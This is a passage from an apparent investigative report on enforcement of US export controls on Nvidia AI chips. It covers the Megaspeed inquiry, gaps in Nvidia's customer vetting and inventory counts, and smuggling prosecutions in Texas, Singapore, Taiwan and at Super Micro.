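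BIS accepted the June audit's recommendations but rejected its conclusion that enforcement for China and Hong Kong was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The rise in BIS's penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, partly supports that argument. But penalties follow violations that have already been found, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted the goods. For AI chips, the auditors have the better argument, because a filing or a fine on another company does not show whether a given server is still in Johor.

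### Lists and prosecutors

When BIS cannot confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on the Unverified List. Listing serves as a warning to exporters but does not ban exports to the buyer. Exporters may no longer use licence exceptions to supply that buyer. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the buyer saying how it will use the goods and that it is willing to accept a check.

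BIS has used the list sparingly. In the Russia and Belarus files, 29 checks ended as "unverified" in fiscal year 2022, and none led to a listing. The next year, 8 of 65 did. In one case, a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but the specialist never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

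The Entity List is much harsher. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on it. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the organisation gets no hearing before it is listed. BIS says it granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025.

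On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to list Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that reportedly bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars, and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reported that BIS cited the risk of advanced computing technology reaching unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A listing cuts off new supplies but does not recover chips already delivered, and a listed company's owners or customers may turn to a company with a different name. Malaysia's government went further than the American rule and told data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). It also disputed the list, saying that only two of the three companies BIS described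 as Malaysian were Malaysian.

When BIS suspects a crime, its own agents investigate and refer the case to the Justice Department. Their investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, for goods of all kinds, and BIS completed 53 administrative cases that year. Both routes are slow. According to the inspector general's May audit, a case usually takes four to five years to investigate and close, by which time most of a smuggled chip's useful life is over. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. A joint statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

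### Why the host government matters

The EAR still apply to a chip abroad, but only the local state has police powers on its territory. An American export control officer therefore has no right to enter a building in Singapore or Shenzhen, search it or compel anyone there to answer questions. BIS instead arranges visits with the host government and the company, so the company usually has some warning.

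A host government can block a check by failing to schedule it. Under its October 2022 policy, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60 days. This puts pressure on the government through its companies, including those that might have welcomed the visit. At the hearing that Lokmat Times reported, David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, said he had not yet seen evidence of long delays to checks in China.

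Cooperation can also fail when the investigating country needs evidence from the United States, as Singapore says happened with Megaspeed. Singapore's police and customs began investigating the company in February 2025 over possible false declarations in purchases of servers. According to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*, investigators suspected that some or all of the servers had gone on from Malaysia to China. Some of the evidence they wanted was in California, at Super Micro, which they believed had supplied the servers. Singapore questioned Megaspeed's then chief executive in June 2025, on the same day that BIS officials interviewed her for a post-shipment check, but it could not compel Super Micro to hand over records kept in the United States.

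Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says its police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help since September 2025, and that it has received "limited information or assistance". The ministry also says Super Micro gave limited cooperation. RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026) reports that Super Micro disputes this, saying it worked openly with the authorities and that Megaspeed was never its customer. By February 2026 the police had not charged the former chief executive. They returned her passport, and the authorities warned her and barred her from the country.

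US officials have said little about the substance of the Megaspeed case. When The Straits Times asked about it in November 2026 for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro arrests. Both governments agreed to keep talking. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that questions about the investigations were for Commerce and Justice. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of the information his government had requested, "Not all of it was forthcoming." The Justice Department may have held back because sharing evidence can expose a criminal case, but it has not publicly given a reason.

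### What Singapore and Malaysia require

Singapore does not enforce American export controls. Its own law punishes false declarations, so a company that misstates the details of a server purchase may commit an offence there whether or not the EAR restrict the chips. Wong said his government was working with Washington on a mechanism that would let America "do its own enforcement", and that Singapore could help America check companies there.

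Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 is a general law on sensitive goods. In July 2025 the country added rules on the export, transit and transshipment of powerful AI chips of American origin, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). These rules don't apply to a chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre and serves a Chinese customer over the network, because the chip never crosses the border. Asked on 12 November 2026 about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would justify investigating a company that bought chips for use in its own data centres. Within a week, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* that Malaysia was investigating the company.

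Also on 12 November, Johari announced that Malaysia would write disclosure requirements for data centres into law. Operators would have to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, counting only chips under American export controls. The government also wants to know who runs each site and where it is. The ministry has begun collecting information, but the Digital Ministry does not expect to put the data centre bill before Parliament until 2027.

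Malaysia could compare chip counts with American export records, and Johari has offered to confirm facts for the American authorities. The electricity figures are much weaker evidence. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts of computing load could mean about 7,800 H100s at full power, twice as many at half power, or none if the building is full of ordinary servers. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Tom's Hardware made the same objection and noted that Johari had not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could sell 500 restricted chips to China and keep reporting the same total, and the ministry would have no way to notice.

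The ministry also had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, thought this understandable because operators had not previously had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out floor space and power, and may not know who uses the machines inside.

### What each kind of check can establish

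Each seller sees only its own orders, so if a data centre buys from Dell, Lenovo and two resellers, each order may look modest and none of the four sellers can see the total. BIS can combine filings, licence records and intelligence about all of them, and demand documents that companies would never show a competitor. A seller acting alone can only stop supplying the buyer and report it, but BIS can fine the buyer, put it on a restricted-party list or refer it to prosecutors, even if the buyer no longer needs its suppliers.

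Companies are better placed than governments to check orders before shipment. BIS made only 3 per cent of its 2025 checks before shipment, whereas a seller can examine every order and refuse one on suspicion alone. Governments usually need more than suspicion. Johari, asked about chips leaving Malaysia illegally, said "We cannot simply accuse" and that he would need to see the shipping manifests first. A seller can also write inspections into the contract, so its staff can visit with the customer's consent and without going through a foreign ministry. It also knows which serial numbers it shipped to that customer, so an inspector can look for those specific chips.

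Neither kind of visit shows who is using the chips over the network. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Helberg said in the briefing covered by The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. The data centre operator's customer records identify the users. A seller can ask for these records before it ships, but a foreign government may need the host country's help to get them.

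## What did Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed find and miss?

Nvidia's staff visited 12 data centres to inspect Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, and reported that every chip was in place. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's count with trade records, which showed about 50,000 more chips. BIS officials also visited Megaspeed in 2024 and 2025 and suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone on to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

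### A Singapore company on paper

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company partly owned by China's central government. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, which carries the Chinese name of Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's managing director. Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, became the owner in November 2023, according to the company records in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as an official cloud partner within four days of the company's creation in 2023, Bloomberg found in a report carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

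In early 2024 Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which began receiving Nvidia servers that June. Aivres, a California server maker, supplied most of them. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) identified Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese firm on the Entity List for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely, because it is a California company and records its sales as one.

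Nobody has published a complete account of what Megaspeed bought. The New York Times counted shipments to Speedmatrix. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, which used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts* reproduces Reuters' findings from Megaspeed's internal contract approvals.

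| Records | Period | What they cover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments to Speedmatrix (The New York Times) | June 2024 to June 2025 | Restricted Nvidia technology | Nearly $2 billion |
| Customs data (Bloomberg) | 2023 to November 2025 | 136,000 Nvidia chips and related hardware | At least $4.6 billion |
| 110 contract approvals (Reuters) | 2024 and 2025 | Equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans | $13.3 billion |

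The Reuters total combines orders to suppliers with deposits from customers, so it may include the same machines more than once.

In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, how the company vetted its customers. They said Nvidia checked whether a buyer had enough electricity to run the chips, where it was incorporated, who was backing it and whether it had Chinese owners. Allen's account appears in a New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed belonged to a company headquartered outside China with "no China shareholders". If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, selling it the chips without a licence would have been illegal.

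Nvidia's conclusion matched the Singapore register, but a register doesn't always show who controls a company. Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, and a Megaspeed human resources manager told The New York Times that this director was never in the office and that most of the directors lived in China. At the address of the shell company that owned Megaspeed, reporters found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. In November 2026 The Straits Times went to Swiftdata's newer address and found an interior design firm that had never heard of it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade networks, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which falls well short of proving that it had a Chinese parent.

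Much of the money behind the purchases was Chinese. Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other firms to rent computing power. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Speedmatrix pledged its whole business to Apex as collateral. BIS put Apex on the Entity List too, which Alibaba calls an error, saying Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Paying in advance does not make Alibaba the parent company, but if Nvidia asked who was backing its customers, as its executives told Allen, it should have learned about payments like these.

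Nvidia officials said that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, saw many, including its ownership claims and possible ties to blacklisted firms. Megaspeed also clearly matched at least one of the warning signs that BIS published for AI chips on 13 May 2025, because it had started buying only after October 2022. But Bloomberg dated most of the purchases to the six weeks before 15 May, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for South-East Asia. Most of the chips had therefore shipped before BIS published its list.

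### The inquiry and the "no sell" list

The size of the orders made BIS suspicious. In September 2024 an official visited Megaspeed's data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which worried BIS because a buyer can show inspectors the goods and then ship them elsewhere. People familiar with the visit told The New York Times that American officials then passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. Unopened boxes are weak evidence of diversion on their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (no relation to Alice Huang), later told the Senate that a data centre may keep new computers packed for weeks or months before installing them.

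In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by Commerce and Justice analysed in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). They needed the indirect sales records because server makers such as Aivres stood between Nvidia and Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singapore police made an end-use check at Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The same month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.

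No rule required Nvidia to do this, and it did not disclose the listing until November 2026. Diaz Trade Law, the firm behind the Legal 500 analysis, notes that a supplier can cut off a customer without any government notice or any match in a screening search. A server maker that checked Megaspeed against the public lists in the autumn of 2025 would therefore have found nothing. BIS listed the company 17 months after Nvidia did. Senator Maria Cantwell had already criticised the delay in a letter described by MeriTalk.

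Nvidia has given two different reasons for the listing. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia sent people to look at shipments to Megaspeed and eventually sensed that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the list. But in a mid-2026 call to a White House official, Teter blamed bad publicity about Alice Huang, a person familiar with the call told Bloomberg. That publicity began only in October 2025. If Jensen Huang's account is right, Nvidia knew by June 2025 that Megaspeed was limiting what inspectors could see.

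### Twelve sites in three countries

Nvidia still vouched for Megaspeed in October 2025. After another visit, a spokesman said that Nvidia employees had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". That description is hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars' worth of chips Megaspeed had imported.

By mid-November Nvidia had made several visits to Megaspeed's data centres, which comprised 12 facilities with eight owners in three South-East Asian countries. It had sent the results to BIS, according to a Bloomberg report that The Business Times published as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia told Bloomberg the visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be".

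To justify that statement, Nvidia needed complete lists of the chips Megaspeed had received and of the places where it kept them, but both lists had gaps.

The list of chips was about 50,000 short of the 136,000 that Bloomberg found in customs data, a gap of more than a third. Many of Nvidia's chips reach data centres through server makers, so its own invoices may not show the final customer. A count for one data-centre company therefore depends on what the server makers report.

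Late deliveries do not explain most of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, and Nvidia may have finished its count before they arrived, but they equal only about a third of the missing 50,000. According to Cryptopolitan, more than half of Megaspeed's imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, its most advanced at the time, and most of those had arrived at least six months earlier. Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips on their visits.

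When Bloomberg pressed Nvidia about the difference in December, the company said it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It would not say how many chips the warehouses held, and it now said it had identified "substantially" all of the products. The warehouses may fully explain the difference, but that would mean Megaspeed, which earns money by renting out computing power, was keeping more than a third of its chips in storage. Nvidia had also based its earlier statement that everything was in place on visits to data centres that did not include the warehouses.

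Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told American officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. The explanation may be innocent, since an operator that only rents out floor space may know its tenant under another company's name. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Megaspeed's account of its sites also differed from the one Nvidia gave Washington. In 2024, Megaspeed told investors that its largest computing cluster was in a "specific area" of an unnamed country, and illustrated this with a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. The rendering does not prove that Megaspeed had machines there, but an inspector who visits only the sites a customer declares will miss any that the customer leaves out.

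Nvidia promised further visits. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, and Nvidia has declined to say whether anyone went back to that site or any other.

### Shipments after the block

Putting Megaspeed on the "no sell" list did not stop the deliveries. Nvidia hardware worth more than $800 million reached Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which recounts a New York Times investigation. Shipping records list most of it as Blackwell equipment. Bloomberg valued the GB300 chips that arrived in November 2025 at $787 million. If the two figures cover the same goods, nearly all the equipment arrived in the month Nvidia announced that everything was in place.

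The New York Times showed Nvidia some of the records in November 2026, and the company has not explained the shipments. Teter said only, "That voluntary block remains in place."

The listing may have covered Nvidia's own sales while server makers went on selling to Megaspeed. It may also have named the parent company but not the subsidiary. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, publicly asked whether the listing covered Speedmatrix. Server makers may also have been filling orders from before June 2025, since Nvidia said that October that Megaspeed had placed no new ones for months. In any of these cases, Nvidia had a list that its sales staff could consult but no means of keeping its chips from the customer.

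Stopping the suppliers would have been more effective than listing the customer. Aivres had sold Megaspeed most of its early machines. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters only in December 2026 that there were no plans to sell to Aivres, which Nvidia was still vetting.

In its defence, Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to stop doing business with Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

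This is some evidence on the question of legal duty. BIS could have stopped the sales at once with an "is informed" letter to Nvidia, or barred every seller by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, and after a year of investigating it had done neither. But officials can tell a supplier that it need not stop without finding that its customer is honest. If they took Nvidia's inventory into account, their answer also depended on a count that was 50,000 chips short. Nvidia later said it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by November 2025, but it did not mention this when it described the government's answer.

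Nvidia's other dealings with Megaspeed did not reflect the block either. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status Nvidia generally withdraws when it stops doing business with a company. In April 2026 Nvidia had applied for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200 chips to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to information released by lawmakers and reported in Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. The lawmakers also said that every Nvidia and AMD application stated that the proposed sale posed a low risk of diversion. Nvidia says all its shipments were legal and authorised.

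Journalists found the shortfall in Nvidia's count by comparing it with customs data. BIS could have made the same comparison and also demanded the server makers' invoices. But people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Justice Department asked BIS in late 2025 to pause its work and that BIS had made no progress since. For about a year, the main public assurance about Megaspeed's chips came from Nvidia, which profited from their sale.

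### What Huang and Teter told Congress

In November 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not concede that his earlier statements were false. He told the senators that Nvidia, like them, was now learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

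In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. That assurance covers only what Nvidia sold, while much of Megaspeed's equipment came through other firms. It also rests on what Nvidia believed, whereas the knowledge standard also covers what a seller had reason to know. An investigator applying that standard would ask about facts such as a customer keeping inspectors away from some of its boxes. Huang maintains that Nvidia has complied with all export rules, and the government has not accused the company of breaking them in this case.

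Huang told House members in a closed interview on 1 December that Teter was responsible for export compliance, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter told them the next day that he was not in charge of it. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that Meeks concluded Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a maker of video game chips. He also said that Teter knew the answers to the committee's questions and described many customers' ties to the Chinese government in detail. So Nvidia's top lawyer knew a good deal about its customers, but it is unclear who had the authority to act on that knowledge across the company.

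Huang could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on the "no sell" list. He told senators he had heard the details behind Teter's decision only that week, about 17 months after the listing.

### A compliance chief and a board committee

On 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three board members. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia originally planned for its trade compliance team to report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on daily business.

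The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. A week later Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer reporting to Huang and the board, instead of through a committee as it had planned. Two other security posts will also report to Huang. Adrian Balfour, chairman of the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that such a double reporting line is normal, but that it matters whether Huang or the board can hire and fire the compliance chief and set their pay, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why all three posts would report to Huang.

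The reporting line matters more at Nvidia than it would elsewhere because Huang had a conflict of interest in this case. He has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang while her company was a large customer, and he told senators that he had not reported it to the board or the government. Nvidia says Teter did not know of it in late summer 2025. A chief executive who can dismiss the compliance chief could obstruct an inquiry into a customer he is close to, whether or not Huang did so.

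It is also unclear how much power the committee has. Nvidia did not immediately answer when Engadget asked whether the committee could halt a sale that compliance staff had flagged or only pass the matter up (*NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). The outside experts may notice things that employees miss, but they are not independent overseers because Nvidia hires them.

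A compliance chief could have made sure that the "no sell" list named Speedmatrix and that the sales and partnership teams used it, but appointing one does not make server makers follow the list or tell Nvidia who their customers are. Nvidia's plan to require cloud providers outside the United States to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence, addresses the problem more directly, because the software would report from wherever the chips are.

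### What nobody has proved

No published evidence shows that a chip went from Megaspeed to China. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Nvidia was still investigating. The contracts that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

Singapore and Malaysia, where Megaspeed was most active, have not settled the matter either. Megaspeed says that Singapore's investigation into alleged diversion ended in 2026 with no action against it, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the investigation would continue. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit to re-export chips and is working with customs to find out whether any left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor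 AI*. Malaysia has required such permits only since July 2025, so earlier shipments would not have needed one.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Shanghai. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 server rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, which holds 72 restricted Blackwell chips, as security for a bank loan, according to loan filings that Bloomberg reviewed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes the relationship as "ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg also found a May 2025 customs record for $11 million of goods flown from Malaysia to another firm linked to the project, in which 7Road holds a stake. The record listed the goods as storage chassis at $264,108 each, which is too much for a storage chassis but within the price range of servers with Nvidia's older restricted chips.

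Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted equipment to the site. Restricted chips reach China through many sellers, and the rack could have come from any of them. The loan filings give the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg traced to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy.

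## What do the smuggling cases show about sellers' vetting of customers?

Nobody has shown whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have described other diversions in much more detail, and their charges cover what buyers told the sellers and how the sellers checked. They allege that in each case somebody lied about who would use the machines. In the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, the accused include the sellers' own staff. Only the Texas case has produced a conviction so far, so most of what follows is allegation.

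### A domestic sale in Texas

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* states that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Hsu had kept the company dormant since 2014, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). In October 2024 it agreed to buy 7,032 chips for $160.8 million.

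The Wire China identified the seller as Lenovo. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that his first order, 60 boards holding up to eight chips each, was for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. He said a later order of 300 boards was for an AI company in Thailand, but the buyer was a Hong Kong logistics firm.

The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo calls the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. That defence is partly fair, since a sale within the United States needs no export licence. But Hao Global had been inactive for a decade, and prosecutors say the conspirators gave vacant office suites as business addresses, so a visit would have shown that the chips were going somewhere else.

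BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta on 24 February 2025 (date from Covering Katy). Eighteen days later, Hao Global arranged another pickup from the seller's distribution centre, according to a BIS agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). The seller, Lenovo, may not have known about the Atlanta shipment, because investigators sometimes keep a stop quiet to see where a scheme leads.

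In May, agents received information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent found workers there covering Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and BIS detained goods worth about $30.3 million. Investigators say about $50 million worth of restricted technology had already reached China. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling and Benlin Yuan of helping to recover the detained goods. Both have pleaded not guilty.

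Some of the evidence was available before anyone tipped off the agents. Since March, export filings for shipments to Canada had described the goods as adapters and left the control classification blank, but Fox's search found these filings only in May. One pallet also carried an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian buyer and destination, although the pallet was in New Jersey. Before shipping, a seller can check from its office whether the delivery address matches the declared user.

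Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised companies to identify the end user even when the customer is American. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, told The Wire China that even if Nvidia vetted its own buyers perfectly, its chips could still be smuggled if a server maker did not do the same.

### Auditors and replica servers

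Super Micro did check on its customer in person. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The AI Diffusion Rule's approaching start date may explain the hurry.

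Super Micro's compliance team wanted evidence that the buyer was the end user before the company released servers, and the defendants allegedly supplied false documents. The team audited a warehouse in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas where the customer claimed to store them. They allegedly reused some of the replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker working on them.

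The Justice Department credits the FBI's investigation, not the company's audit, with revealing the scheme. Replicas can fool an auditor who only counts boxes and reads stickers. Switching the machines on would expose them, but this takes far longer when thousands are in packaging. Storing that many machines is itself a reason to ask questions, as it was with Megaspeed. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm, and they recommend that inspectors check everyone present against names and credentials the company submitted beforehand.

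Liaw's position matters as much as the replicas. He sat on the board and was senior vice-president for business development, so his job was to increase sales. If the allegations are true, he helped falsify documents that the company's own compliance staff were checking, and customer questionnaires are not designed to detect falsification by an insider.

Liaw and Sun have pleaded not guilty, and Chang was not in American custody when they did so, according to Tom's Hardware. The court delayed Liaw's trial until March 2027 after a grand jury subpoenaed Supermicro, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Prosecutors have not charged the company, as it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August, Supermicro said an inquiry had found no evidence that current senior managers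 knew of the alleged scheme, Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune. That finding does not cover former managers, and the company's own board led the inquiry.

### End-user statements in Singapore

Defendants in Singapore are accused of lying to server suppliers about the end users. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, allegedly conspired to mislead Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly told the suppliers that one of Aperia's companies would be the end user of the servers. Another man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company he controlled would keep its servers and lease them out. The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025)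 reported that prosecutors told a court early on that the case involved transactions worth $390 million.

The buyers also promised not to pass the servers to anyone but the authorised user, according to the charge sheets quoted in ThePrint's *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. Such a promise concerns what the buyer will do after delivery, so a seller cannot verify it when it is made, and only a later visit can test it.

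Singapore's police began investigating 22 people and companies in February 2025, according to the force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Dell told reporters that it stopped all sales and support to Aperia International that month because of concerns about diversion. Dell's statement does not make clear whether it acted before or after the arrests, so it is hard to credit its vetting with the discovery.

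Like Megaspeed, Aperia Cloud Services was an official Nvidia cloud partner. Aperia bought 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips, and Bloomberg later traced the servers to a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang, according to Business Today. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale but could not establish how the servers got to Shanghai or whether Huang arranged it.

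The statements did little to stop the servers from being diverted, but they gave the police grounds for a fraud case. A person who defrauds a supplier in Singapore faces up to 20 years in prison. The police have also barred the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with the proceeds. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged three Aperia companies in July 2026 and have since charged a fifth person.

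### The site check in Taiwan

The procedure for buying B300 servers in Taiwan required the strictest vetting in any of these cases. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), citing the prosecutors' statement, reports that the buyer had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and end use for both Nvidia and Super Micro, and agree not to resell. For an order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from the two companies also had to inspect the site.

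A small server company, Flying Tiger Technology, ordered 130 machines, supposedly for a rented facility run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the facility lacked the electricity and bandwidth for that many. Nvidia's distribution manager, whom prosecutors identify only as Chang, allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order anyway and claimed that the required verification was complete. Super Micro then agreed to the sale.

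An honest check of the power supply would have taken minutes. Even at the rated power of Nvidia's older H100 servers, 130 machines would need about 1.3 megawatts, and an inspector can compare that with the capacity in the building's lease. This was one of the checks Nvidia had described to Gregory Allen. In Taiwan, the rule existed, but the companies relied on people who stood to gain from the sale to apply it.

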